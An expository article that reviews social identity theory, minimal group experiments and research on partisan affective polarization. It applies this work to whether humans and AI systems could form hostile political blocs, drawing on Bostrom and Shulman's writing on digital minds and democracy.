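# Social identity, group bias and political hostility between humans and AI systems

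## What does it mean for humans and AIs to form opposed groups?

Social identity is the part of a person's sense of self that comes from belonging to a group, such as a nation, a religion or a profession. Psychologists have studied it since the early 1970s, largely to explain why people treat members of their own group (the ingroup) differently from members of another (the outgroup). In nearly all of that research, both groups are human. Artificial intelligence makes a new pairing possible, between people and language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and act on language.

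Politically, the most concerning outcome is that humans and AIs form hostile blocs, which are groups whose members act together politically against another group. No AI system votes today, so nobody can observe such blocs directly. The indirect evidence comes from conflicts between human groups, experiments in which people interact with machines, tests of how language models treat people, and opinion polls.

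### How a group identity takes hold

The psychologist Muzafer Sherif had argued that groups turn hostile when they compete for something only one of them can have. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) accepted this as a partial explanation, but thought it neglected how people come to feel that they belong to a group. They proposed social identity theory to fill that gap.

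Tajfel and Turner placed social behaviour on a spectrum. Near one end, people deal with each other as individuals, as old friends do. Near the other, they deal with each other as group members and personal qualities hardly count, as with soldiers of opposing armies in a battle or negotiators for two parties to a bitter dispute. Tajfel and Turner argued that people want to think well of themselves and, since part of the self comes from groups, want their groups to compare well with others. Groups may therefore compete for standing even when there is nothing material to win. Tajfel's laboratory experiments, in which people favoured strangers who shared an arbitrary label with them, had suggested the idea. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers have largely given up the related hypothesis that a favourable comparison raises the individual member's self-esteem, for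 lack of evidence.

Tajfel and Turner argued that people tend to act more as group members and less as individuals when their groups are in open conflict, or when they believe nobody can leave their group for a better one. No human can become a language model, so by this reasoning group behaviour should be more likely between people and AI systems, other things being equal.

Everyone belongs to many groups, however, and most of these memberships have little influence at any given moment. Salience is how readily a given identity comes to mind and guides judgment in a situation. In 1987 Turner and colleagues published self-categorization theory, which mainly explains salience. *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* (Hornsey, 2008) describes the three levels at which the theory says people define themselves: as a human being, as a member of one human group among others, and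 as a particular individual. As one level becomes more salient, the others become less so.

Cargile's *Self-Categorization Theory* gives the example of a woman who compares her fellow Americans with Germans and notices that the two groups differ in formality. At that moment she sees herself as an American rather than as a unique person, an African American or a human. Which category she uses depends on accessibility and fit. Accessibility is her readiness to use a category, which depends on her habits, motives and values. Fit is how well the category matches what she observes, and part of it is the ratio of the average difference between groups to the average difference within the group.

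Suppose an observer rates two Americans 3 and 4 for formality on a ten-point scale, and two Germans 7 and 8. The average gap between an American and a German is 4 points, and the gap between the two Americans is 1. The ratio of these gaps is 4, so nationality is a good way to group these people. Now suppose a chatbot joins and the conversation turns to childhood illnesses, which all four people have had and the chatbot has not. The difference between the nationalities is now almost nothing compared with the difference between the people and the chatbot, so "human" becomes the better-fitting category. Ordinarily "human" is too broad to be much use, because everyone present is human.

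Fit also depends on whether members behave as others expect. A chatbot that consoles a grieving user does not closely match the stereotype of a machine, which should weaken the category too.

Once a category is salient, people see themselves and their fellow members less as individuals and more as interchangeable examples of the group. Turner and his colleagues called this depersonalization. People in that state follow the group's norms, which can be kind or cruel. Hornsey reports that, in research on crowds, anonymity makes people more responsive to whatever norm the setting implies, including helpful ones. A salient human identity could in principle carry a norm of decency towards machines.

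### From sorting to political conflict

Talk of "humans against AI" conflates four different steps. People may sort others into "human" and "machine". They may treat their own kind better, with or without ill will towards others (ingroup favouritism). They may dislike the other kind or wish to harm it (outgroup hostility). And they may act against it as a political bloc.

Sorting humans and AIs into groups, favouring one group, being hostile to the other and joining a bloc are different things, and a researcher who observes one may still know little about the next. Suppose an insurer has both people and language models handling claims. A customer has sorted the handlers once she notices which are human and which are models. She shows favouritism if she rates a human handler higher for identical work because the handler is human. She shows hostility if, for example, she pays to have a model's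 rating lowered when no human gains by it. She belongs to a bloc if she joins with others to deny AI systems any legal standing because they are AI systems.

Sorting people into groups and favouring one's own group are the most closely linked parts of group opposition. Tajfel and Turner concluded from laboratory experiments that mere awareness of another group was enough to trigger favouritism. Outside the laboratory, they thought three further conditions were needed. People must see the membership as part of who they are, the situation must prompt comparison on a quality that matters, and the other group must seem worth comparing with. A person who thinks of a language model as a sort of calculator may meet none of these conditions. Later work has also found that identifying strongly with a group is less closely tied to favouring it than previously thought. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive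 Science notes that competitive settings increase the bias and cooperative ones reduce it.

People can favour their own group without being hostile to outsiders. In 1906, the sociologist William Graham Sumner assumed that loyalty within a group and hatred of outsiders grow together. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, compared that assumption with the evidence, including a study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa that she had published with Donald Campbell. Almost every group rated itself above all the others on traits such as honesty and trustworthiness, but the correlation between how highly a group regarded itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders was essentially .00. One informant described the common attitude as "we have our ways and they have their ways." A sample of 30 groups is small enough to miss a weak link, but it should have revealed the strong one that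 Sumner described.

Favouritism can still do a great deal of damage. Brewer lists studies in which people were slower to help outsiders when the need was ambiguous, and less willing to give them the benefit of the doubt. Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014), in *With Malice Toward None*, argue that unequal treatment comes more readily from helping an advantaged group than from harming a disadvantaged one. So if people treat an AI system worse than they treat a person, it may be because they reserve their goodwill for people. Hostility can also exist without favouritism. Brewer compares hatred of a group by someone with no ingroup loyalty to a phobia, and does not count it as group behaviour. Many people might detest chatbots without feeling any special bond with the rest of humanity.

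The same ambiguity affects affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings toward their own political side and toward the other. The gap can widen because people grow fonder of their own side or because they come to loathe their opponents, and only the second is hostility.

In Brewer's account, favouritism turns into hostility mainly through perceived threat. She cites a study of Black South Africans by John Duckitt and Thobi Mphuthing. Those who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes towards Afrikaners, but not towards English-speaking whites or whites in general. Duckitt and Mphuthing attributed the difference to perceived conflict. If identity alone had produced the hostility, it should have extended to all three groups.

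Even hostility may not lead to organised politics. Brewer points out that contempt tends to produce avoidance, and groups have lived in mutual contempt for long periods without fighting. Leaders can change this by using an existing division to gain or keep power. The danger is greatest when a single division splits a society into two large groups. Political opposition can also arise with little dislike, as when two groups with different interests each bargain for a larger share of a budget.

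### Why democracy comes into it

Some philosophers think AI systems might hold political standing, which would make opposition between humans and AIs matter more to politics. Democratic theorists usually settle who belongs in an electorate by asking whom its decisions affect, or who must obey them. Beckman and Rosenberg (2022) observe in *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence* that an AI system would qualify if it stood in the relevant one of these relations to the decisions. They also examine two further conditions, agency and "patiency", which means having interests that count morally.

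*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues from the example of an imagined AI called Emma, whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. Emma would live under laws and economic rules, and would seem to have the same interest in shaping them as anyone else. But she cannot vote, own property or enter contracts of her own accord. Her makers also prevent her from forming political opinions, because they fear annoying some customers.

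No one knows whether any existing AI system has morally important interests. The AI company Anthropic treats the question as open, writing in its constitution for its language model, Claude, that it wants neither to overstate the likelihood that Claude has moral status nor to dismiss it (quoted in ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*).

The political problem is hard because digital minds could come to greatly outnumber humans. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) starts from the fact that anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly. If some digital minds had the same moral status as humans, and each had a vote, they could soon form an enormous majority, which would give them control of taxes, welfare payments and property law under ordinary democratic principles. Shulman and Bostrom use universal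 basic income as an example. An equal payment to every mind would have to fall below what a human needs to live on, because the number of recipients would keep growing. If payments instead depended on how much each recipient would benefit, most of the money would go to digital minds, since the same amount buys them far more life. The interests of humans and digital minds would then diverge regardless of how they felt about each other.

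*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) argues that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. In their earlier paper, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a mind that copies itself might have to share a single vote with all its copies. They also consider designing new minds to favour keeping certain human privileges, though they see a moral problem with engineering someone's consent. They think a bargain is possible, since humans might do very well on 0.01 per cent of the world's resources if digital minds made it vastly richer. They also worry that digital minds could instead become "an abused subordinate caste".

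However, even a majority of AI voters would not take control as a group if they split between parties much as people do. The fear of a digital majority is therefore partly a fear that AI systems would vote as a bloc, and that humans and AI systems would come to see each other as enemies.

Democracies cope badly with a single dominant division. Losers accept an election result more easily when they expect to win another one and do not think the winners mean to ruin them. Brewer cites the political scientist Seymour Martin Lipset, who regarded cross-cutting ties as a precondition of stable democracy. Such ties make opponents in one group allies in another, as when supporters of rival parties attend the same church. The division between humans and AI systems could become the dominant kind that Brewer thinks most dangerous. If one side could multiply at will, the other could not count on its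 turn in government. But some ties might cross this division. Shulman and Bostrom expect that people could be closer to the AI systems that serve as their advisers, administrators and assistants than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

### What the AI side would need

A conflict with two sides also requires AI systems that identify as a group. Tajfel and Turner define a group as people who see themselves as members of the same category, have some emotional stake in it and broadly agree on how to evaluate it. Being labelled by others is not enough, although they add that a label everyone applies can, in the long run, strongly influence how a group defines itself. It is unclear whether the idea of an emotional stake applies to language models, but researchers can at least test whether a model describes itself as a member of a group and whether it favours other AI systems over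 people.

Developers help shape how AI systems see themselves. Anthropic uses its constitution, which sets out how Claude should be and behave, at various stages of training. No human group has had its self-image written for it so directly. Tajfel and Turner observed that low-status groups often looked favourably on the groups above them, even where resources were very unequal, and that antagonism grew when the lower group rejected its inferior image and with it the existing order. If AI systems followed the same pattern, the self-image developers give them could matter a good deal to whether they became hostile to humans, but nobody knows whether they would follow it.

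AI systems might also act together with no sense of "us". Bostrom and Shulman point out that if an AI's goals don't refer to itself, copying it produces a population with identical motives. Its members would cooperate because each wants the same outcome. Such a population could act as a bloc without favouring its own members or disliking outsiders, and social identity theory would explain little about its behaviour.

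Political conflict over AI may well come sooner between hostile groups of humans, divided by what they believe about AI, than between humans and AIs. Bostrom and Shulman judged in 2023 that existing AI systems could not effectively defend any interests they had and would depend on human advocates. Language models now argue far better than they did then, but they would still need human voters and legislators to give them standing. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* warns that the whole subject could become a matter of political tribalism, since the stakes are high and clear evidence is unlikely to settle it.

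## Is a group label enough to make people discriminate?

Tajfel and Turner's claim that mere awareness of another group triggers favouritism comes from experiments that Tajfel began in Bristol around 1970. Members of real groups usually know one another, share a past and sometimes compete with outsiders for money or power. Tajfel instead created what psychologists call minimal groups, which are based only on an arbitrary label and have no history, contact or shared interest. Jaap Rabbie may have run such experiments earlier, as Iacoviello (2023) notes, but later researchers mostly copied Tajfel's.

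Tajfel described the first of these experiments in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, a 1970 article for Scientific American. Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments* gives the details. Sixty-four boys aged 14 and 15 from one school estimated, in sets of eight, how many dots flashed on a screen. The experimenters then told each boy that he was, for instance, an "overestimator" or an "underestimator", as if his estimates had decided the label, but they had assigned the boys at random.

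Each boy then worked alone through a booklet, dividing small sums between two other boys. He knew the recipients only by code number and group, and he could not award money to himself. According to Lumen Learning, the boys believed these awards would help determine everyone's pay. They divided the money fairly when both recipients came from the same group, but when the recipients came from different groups, a large majority of the boys gave more to the member of their own.

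A second experiment, which Tajfel published with Billig, Bundy and Flament in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), used taste in art as its cover story. The participants were 48 boys, according to Neeson's revision notes, *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination*. They judged 12 paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky, and the experimenters assigned them at random to a "Klee group" or a "Kandinsky group". This time Tajfel and his colleagues designed the booklets to show what the boys were trying to achieve.

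### What the choices reveal

The booklets contained payoff matrices, which are tables of possible awards. Blank (2003), in *Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reproduces a classic one:

| Ingroup member gets | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgroup member gets | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |

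The allocator picks one column. Each step to the right gives the ingroup member one more point and the outgroup member two more. An allocator who wants equal shares picks the middle column, where each member gets 13 points. An allocator who wants as much as possible for the ingroup picks the last column, where the ingroup member gets 19 points and the outgroup member gets 25. That column also has the largest total, 44 points. An allocator who wants the ingroup to be as far ahead as possible picks the first column, where the ingroup member gets 7 points and the outgroup member gets 1. The ingroup member then leads by 6 points, but gets 12 fewer than in the last column.

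One choice could be careless, and a column between the extremes is hard to interpret, so researchers present the same matrix again with the rows swapped. The ingroup member's points then run from 1 to 25 and the outgroup member's from 7 to 19, so the last column gives the ingroup both the most points and the biggest lead. Someone who cares only about how many points the ingroup gets will pick the last column both times, while someone who cares only about the lead will pick the first column in the original and the last column in the swapped version.

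A "pull score" measures how far one aim draws a person away from another. The columns are numbered from 0 on the left to 12 on the right. Blank imagines a person who picks column 10 in the swapped version (21 points for the ingroup, 17 for the outgroup) and column 3 in the original (10 and 7). The pull of the lead on profit is 10 − 3 = 7. To find the pull of profit on the lead, each choice is scored by how close it comes to the biggest lead, which gives 10 in the swapped version and 9 in the original, so the pull is 10 − 9 = 1. This person cares much more about being ahead than about the ingroup's earnings. Blank treats the remaining 4 of the 12 possible points as the pull of fairness. Someone who always picks the middle column scores 0 on both of the first two pulls and 12 on fairness.

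Tajfel and Turner report that people reliably favoured their own group in such experiments, though fairness also influenced their choices. When people favoured their own group, they cared more about its lead over the other group than about its total, and they accepted fewer points for it if the other group got fewer still.

A modest average bias may, however, come from a minority who discriminate strongly, alongside many people who hardly discriminate at all. In one experiment, Blank sorted 32 participants by their strongest pull, splitting ties between categories. The strongest pull was fairness for 15.5 of them, the ingroup's lead for 7, the outgroup's lead for 2, maximising the total for 1 and minimising it for 6.5. The average pull of the ingroup's lead was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The sample is small, and Blank warns that random choices can look like fairness.

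### Why favour a stranger with the same label?

If people want their group to compare well with others, as Tajfel and Turner thought, the boys may have been using money to keep score, since it was the only thing on which the Klee and Kandinsky groups could be compared. This would explain why they accepted less money for their own group so that it would get more than the other.

The explanation also implies that people should be more biased where the comparison matters to them. Turner tested this with 144 male undergraduates, who discussed an issue in groups of three and then rated each group's work. They were told that the discussion tested verbal intelligence. Arts students, who believed that verbal intelligence was important for them, favoured their own group's work more than science students did. Evidence is mixed on the hypothesis that discriminating raises self-esteem. Some minimal group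 experiments support it, while *Ethnicity- and Sex-Based Discrimination and the Maintenance of Self-Esteem* cites research suggesting that it may hold only for people who identify with their group.

Self-categorization theory can explain this discrimination without the self-esteem motive. In a minimal group experiment, the label is almost the only thing participants know about each other, so it easily becomes salient. Depersonalization should then lead them to treat people who share the label more like themselves. This fits one of Turner's own experiments, in which people divided money between themselves and an anonymous stranger and kept relatively less when the stranger shared their label.

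If people follow the norms of a salient group, changing the norms should change the bias. *Minimal Group Effect* (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas) describes a 2017 review by Pechar and Kranton that supports this. Bias increased when experimenters first prompted people to think about loyalty or competition, and decreased when they emphasised equality. It also increased when experimenters made the group identity more salient, for example by telling participants they had chosen their group.

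The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues proposed a more self-interested explanation. A boy in Tajfel's experiment could not set his own pay, which other boys were deciding at the same time. If a boy in the Klee group expected its members to favour each other, he would expect his earnings to depend mainly on them, and he might favour them as his part of an unspoken exchange. They called this bounded generalized reciprocity. It is "generalized" because the person who returns a favour need not be the person who received it, and "bounded" because people expect this only within their own group.

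In 1993 Karp, Jin, Yamagishi and Shinotsuka tested whether a group label is enough by giving some participants a fixed payment, so that nobody else's decisions could affect what they earned. Those participants did not favour their own group, which is hard to explain if a label alone is enough.

Another test varies what the partner knows. *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game* (Imagawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1997 study in which Jin and Yamagishi did this with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by being selfish, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. All the participants knew that their partner belonged to their own group. Some knew that their partner was also aware of this, and others knew that their partner was not. Someone who simply likes fellow members should cooperate either way,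 but someone who hopes for reciprocity or fears a bad reputation has less reason to cooperate with a partner who doesn't know they share a group. Jin and Yamagishi found favouritism only when both players knew they shared a group and knew that the other knew it.

Later experiments have not always agreed. Horita and Hamada (2024), in *Revisiting the bounded generalized reciprocity model*, ran a similar test with 394 people in a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. Participants favoured their own group whether or not the recipient knew which group they belonged to. A prisoner's dilemma with 429 people gave similar results. In the dictator game, people who worried more about others' opinions were no more generous to their own group, although the theory attributes favouritism to fear for one's reputation. Yamagishi himself, with Makimura, repeated the 1993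 experiment using groups whose members really interacted. Makimura and Yamagishi (2003) found favouritism even among people whose earnings did not depend on others, and concluded that neither reciprocity nor social identity explained their results.

The best overall estimate comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu. They pooled experiments on cooperation, including some with real groups, and found that people cooperated more with ingroup members than with outgroup members by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32). If cooperation follows a bell curve, a random choice towards an ingroup member is more cooperative than a random choice towards an outgroup member about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no bias.

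Balliet and his colleagues found that participants favoured their own group less in games where they did not depend on one another, such as dictator games (d = 0.19), than in games where they did (d = 0.42). The bias was also larger when both sides knew who belonged to which group. Expected reciprocity therefore probably explains much of the bias, although the two kinds of game differ in other ways too. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since some favouritism remains when nobody can return the favour.

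### Doubts about the experiments

Participants who receive a label and then a booklet full of labels may conclude that the experimenter wants them to use the labels. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Tajfel and Turner replied that participants' accounts after the sessions showed no common idea of how they ought to behave. Only a tiny minority had some idea of the hypothesis, and they did not always act in line with it. Tajfel also argued that a demand effect would not explain why the boys found competition the obvious response. They could have read the situation as a hint to share fairly, or to cooperate in getting as much money as possible out of the experimenters.

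That is a reasonable reply, but it makes the result less general, because a setting without the same hint may not trigger competition. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique from 2026, objects that the experiments remove the information people normally use to share things out, such as merit, need and past favours. Without it, participants have only the group label to go on. Outside the laboratory, people usually know more about each other, and norms against blatant favouritism restrain them.

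The basic effect seems to extend beyond British schoolboys. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though to different degrees. An earlier comparison found more favouritism in the United States than in Japan. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008* is a plan to test more than 200 people in each of more than 50 nations and compare bias towards a minimal group with bias towards a cousin or a compatriot.

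A more basic criticism is that the effect may not need groups. A boy who is told that another boy is also in the Klee group learns both that they share a group and that they are alike in one respect. Deschrijver and Ramsey separated the two by leaving out the groups in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity* (2025). In seven experiments with more than 1,400 people in Britain, each participant estimated a number of dots, chose between paintings or tossed a coin. The participant then learned one other person's answer or coin toss result and divided money without any mention of groups.

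In the experiments that measured the gap most simply, participants gave 43.1 per cent more money to people whose result matched their own than to people whose result differed. Even a matching coin toss produced a bias. *Group bias and discrimination* (Ramsey, 2025) describes a direct comparison with 476 people, in which half did the coin task with groups and half without. Both halves showed a similar pattern. Ramsey suggests that people find any mismatch slightly unpleasant, much as they do the word "red" in blue letters. The University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025) quotes Deschrijver as calling the implications for preventing discrimination "highly speculative".

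A supporter of social identity theory could answer that two people whose coins both land heads may think of themselves as a pair even if the experimenter never calls them one. There is also older evidence that groups add something to similarity. In 1973 Billig and Tajfel found that people discriminated more when they were openly assigned to groups at random than when they were similar but not grouped. Ramsey does not claim that group identity is unimportant, but the new experiments show that unequal treatment is weak evidence of it. A person might be less generous to an AI system because it is different from her, without thinking of humans as a group. Other researchers have since run related experiments with AI systems as the recipients, and some with language models as the allocators.

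### Favouring one group without harming another

People who give more to the ingroup than to the outgroup may be generous to one, mean to the other, or both. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs a recipient who belongs to neither group, and *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups* included such people. In one part of the study, the experimenters arbitrarily labelled participants A or B. Most participants gave the outgroup the same as they gave unattached people, including 57 of the 79 As (72 per cent) and 70 of the 87 Bs (80 per cent). Among supporters of two rival political movements in Thailand, the study found discrimination against the outgroup as well as favouritism towards the ingroup. The experimenters concluded that discrimination against an outgroup requires conflict or rivalry.

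People also tend to avoid harming the other group when they can help their own without doing so. In one game, players receive money that they can keep or put into one of two pools. Both pools benefit the player's own group. The within-group pool has no effect on the other group, while the between-group pool costs it money. According to *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, players in minimal groups seldom used the between-group pool, though it would have put their own group further ahead.

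This seems to conflict with Tajfel's finding that people would give up some of their own group's profit to get a lead over the other group. One possible reason is that his matrix had no harmless option, since every column that changed the ingroup's points also changed the outgroup's. But the early experiments also show signs of meanness. Tajfel and Turner report that people dividing money between two outgroup members chose smaller totals than they did for two ingroup members, even though larger totals would have cost their own group nothing.

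People may favour their own group less when they are distributing harms rather than benefits, but the evidence is mixed. In the 1990s Amélie Mummendey and her colleagues asked people to distribute unpleasant things, such as noise, instead of money, and found that favouritism weakened or disappeared. People may feel more need to justify harming someone than withholding a benefit, and an arbitrary label is a poor justification. But Tajfel's 1971 paper reported favouritism with penalties as well as rewards, and Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues say that few of the studies in the 2017 review confirmed the difference between benefits and harms. Balliet and his colleagues, however, found that bias in cooperation came from favouring the ingroup rather than from treating the outgroup badly.

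Brewer's 1999 article offers a reason to expect that people can favor their own group without being hostile to outsiders. Humans depend on cooperation, but cannot know everyone well enough to judge whom to trust. Group membership gives them a shortcut, because members can expect help from one another. This requires people to trust insiders more than outsiders, but not to wish outsiders ill. The explanation is close to Yamagishi's view and fits Brewer's evidence from East Africa. People can use a label to decide whom to be generous to, which is enough for unequal treatment, but the label gives them little reason to want outsiders to be worse off. A contest that only one side can win does give them a reason, as Sherif found with boys at a summer camp.

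## How do political identities turn into mutual dislike?

Only one side can win an election, so political parties are a good place to look for group loyalty turning into hostility. Unlike the boys in the Klee and Kandinsky groups, party supporters mostly chose their side, have a history with their opponents and disagree with them about how to run the country. In the United States and several other democracies, party supporters feel much colder towards their opponents than they did a few decades ago. Researchers disagree about whether people are reacting to the party label or to the policies that come with it, and about how much the dislike matters.

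### Measuring dislike

Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer. They ask people to rate each party from 0 to 100, where 0 is cold, 100 is warm and 50 is neither. They then subtract each person's rating of the other party from the rating of their own. Someone who gives her own party 70 and the other party 30 scores 40. So does someone who gives them 95 and 55, although he feels slightly warm towards the other party, and someone who gives them 45 and 5 and likes neither. *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?* (Bankert and Zingher, 2026) uses only the rating of the other party, partly because the score mixes favouritism with hostility.

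Social distance questions ask how willing people are to have members of the other party in their lives. The best-known question asks parents how they would feel if their child married someone from that party. Some parents who object may simply not want to hear about politics. The Niskanen Center's *Political tribalism is overstated* describes a study in which many people disapproved of an in-law from either party because they expected anyone with a party label to talk too much about politics.

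Other researchers study behaviour by asking people to share money with a stranger whose party they know, or to choose between candidates for a job or a scholarship.

These measures can give quite different impressions. When Bankert and Zingher surveyed Americans in August 2024, party supporters rated the other side at only 24 degrees on average. But their average on a social distance scale from 0 to 1 was just 0.36. The correlation between feeling cold and wanting distance was 0.27. Many people who feel cold towards the other party would evidently still work or socialise with its supporters.

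### How feelings have changed

Until 2012, research on polarization in the American public mostly measured how far apart people's policy views were. Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes (2012), in *Affect, Not Ideology*, argued that feelings towards the other side were a better measure. Using decades of national surveys, they found that Americans' ratings of their own party had stayed at around 70 degrees on a 0-to-100 scale, while ratings of the other party had fallen by about 15 points since 1988, to just above 30 in 2008. For comparison, Protestants gave Catholics 66 and Democrats gave big business 51.

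The answers about marriage changed even more. In 1960, 5 per cent of Republicans and 4 per cent of Democrats said they would be displeased if their child married a supporter of the other party. In 2008, 27 per cent of Republicans and 20 per cent of Democrats said they would be somewhat or very upset. By 2010, 49 and 33 per cent said somewhat or very unhappy. Attitudes are unlikely to have changed that much in two years, so the wording probably explains part of the difference. The 1960 interviews were also face to face, while the 2008 survey was online. Still, British figures changed much less overall between 1960 and 2008. The share who objected fell from 12 to 10 per cent among Conservatives, although it rose from 3 to 19 per cent among Labour supporters.

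Americans' feelings have cooled further since then. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reports ratings from the American National Election Study, which has used the thermometer since the 1960s. In interviews, the average rating of the other party was 48 in 1978, 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. People who fill in the survey themselves give ratings 6 to 8 points lower, because some people soften their views when they talk to an interviewer.

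Elsewhere, people have also come to like their own parties less. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2025), in *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies*, examined 143 elections held between 1961 and 2022. Ratings of people's favourite party trended downwards in eleven of the twelve countries, and ratings of other parties did so in nine. When both ratings fall, the gap between them can stay the same.

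Suppose voters used to rate their own party 8 out of 10 and other parties 4, and now rate them 7 and 3. The gap is 4 points both times. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva measure each feeling from the neutral midpoint of 5, so "in-party love" has fallen from 3 to 2 and "out-party hate" has risen from 1 to 2. Dislike grew relative to liking in ten of the twelve countries they studied, and the trend was statistically significant in six. In recent elections, dislike was stronger than liking in Canada, Greece, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

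However, "hate" is a strong word for a rating of 3 out of 10. As Good Authority points out, the feeling thermometer measures only warmth and favourability, and a voter may reasonably feel cooler towards a party that has moved away from her views.

### What people do to their opponents

Political dislike affects how people treat each other outside politics. Iyengar and Westwood (2015), in *Fear and Loathing across Party Lines*, asked Americans to award a scholarship to one of two school leavers after reading their records. For some participants, one candidate had been president of the Young Democrats and the other of the Young Republicans. About 80 per cent of party supporters chose the candidate from their own party, and the candidates' grades made no significant difference. A Democrat had only a 30 per cent chance of choosing the Republican even when the Republican had better grades.

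Other participants chose between a white candidate and a Black one. Black participants picked the Black candidate 73 per cent of the time, and white participants 56 per cent. Iyengar and Westwood think social norms explain the contrast between race and party. Most Americans feel some pressure not to discriminate by race, or at least not to be seen doing it, but political leaders openly attack the other party and few people object when voters do the same.

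Since only one candidate could win the scholarship, the choice doesn't show whether people were helping their own side or hurting the other. Iyengar and Westwood separated the two by giving 1,252 people $10 at a time to share with strangers, some of whom had no stated party. In a dictator game, people gave 67 cents more to a supporter of their own party than to a stranger with no stated party, and 63 cents less to a supporter of the other party. In a trust game, the experimenters tripled whatever a person gave, and the recipient could return some of it. People then gave supporters of their own party only 30 cents more than strangers with no stated party, but still gave supporters of the other party 63 cents less.

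The penalty matters because arbitrary labels, such as A and B, seldom produce one. In the trust game, though, some of it could be caution rather than dislike, because anyone who expects an opponent to keep the money has good reason to send less.

Giving an opponent 63 cents less is also different from wanting to hurt him. In *The Limits of Partisan Prejudice*, Lelkes and Westwood (2017) ran five studies to find out how far people would go. People who felt more hostile towards the other party avoided its supporters more and wanted better treatment for their own side. But the most hostile were no more likely than the least hostile to harm opponents on purpose. The studies dated from 2014, before Donald Trump's first presidency, but a large replication, *Are there Still Limits on Partisan Prejudice?* (2019), found no increase in partisan prejudice by 2017.

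People may also have politicians in mind when they give the other party a low rating. According to Good Authority, some research suggests that the words "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party" make people think mainly of leaders and activists. The surveys of 1980 and 1982, which included questions about both the parties and their supporters, are consistent with this. Iyengar and colleagues report that people gave the other party 47 degrees and its supporters 53 in 1980, and 44 and 49 in 1982. So an American who gives the other party 26 degrees today may still get on well with a neighbour who votes for it.

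### Is it the label or the policies?

Iyengar and colleagues argued that identifying with a party is enough to make people think badly of the opposition. They cited Tajfel's experiments, although those are better evidence for favouritism than for dislike. They also tested whether policy views predicted the gap in people's feelings about the parties. Views on cultural issues such as abortion did not, and views on welfare and government spending did so only moderately. They concluded that most of the dislike had little to do with policy. But the most and least ideological supporters on welfare differed in this gap about as much as strong and weak supporters of a party did, so if views on welfare are too weak to explain much of the dislike, strength of party support is too.

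In Lilliana Mason's more developed account, the main cause of dislike is sorting, the process by which party comes to line up with people's other identities. If a town has two parties and two churches, and each party draws half its voters from each church, then half of any voter's political opponents worship with her. If each church instead votes entirely for a different party, none of her opponents worship with her, and losing an election feels like a defeat for her church as well. This change can happen without anyone changing their mind about policy. Mason (2015) thinks something like this has produced an American electorate that may agree on many things but still cannot get along.

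American parties have sorted by race and religion, and many neighbourhoods now lean heavily towards one party. Mason found that strong party supporters were much less hostile to the other side if they had cross-cutting identities, such as a moderate or mixed ideology. This fits her theory, but policy disagreement could also explain it, because people whose party and ideology match tend to disagree with the other party about more things. Scientific American describes survey research in which even conservatives with very liberal policy views felt cold towards liberals. Policy disagreement is a harder explanation to support there, though the survey covered only some issues and may have missed the ones these people cared about.

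Surveys cannot easily show whether people dislike someone's party or their opinions, because people can infer a good deal about someone's opinions from a party label. Experimenters can vary the two separately. In *The Policy Basis of Measured Partisan Animosity in the United States*, Orr and Huber (2020) asked participants to read short descriptions of imaginary people and rate how warmly they felt towards them. A description might be of a South Carolinian who enjoys watching sports, is a Democrat and wants the government to make it easier to buy a gun. The party and the policy view varied at random, and some participants saw only one of them.

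Orr and Huber found that when participants knew only a person's party or only their policy view, sharing a party increased warmth toward that person about 71 per cent as much as agreeing on policy. When participants knew both, the effect of party fell by about 52 per cent and the effect of policy by about 10 per cent, leaving party with about 38 per cent as much effect as policy. On the whole, participants preferred a member of the other party who agreed with them on policy to a member of their own party who did not.

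In *The Nature of Affective Polarization* (2021), Nicholas Dias and Yphtach Lelkes thought that identity might still explain this result. Democrats who dislike the South Carolinian may do so because he is a disloyal Democrat rather than because they care so much about guns. To test this, Dias and Lelkes compared views that people associate with a party with equally prominent views that people don't. The party-branded views nearly erased the effect of party, while the unbranded views reduced it by only about a third. When they linked an unbranded view to a party at random, it had the same kind of effect as a branded one. They concluded that identity is the main cause of partisan dislike, though they too found that policy views had a larger total effect on thermometer ratings than party did.

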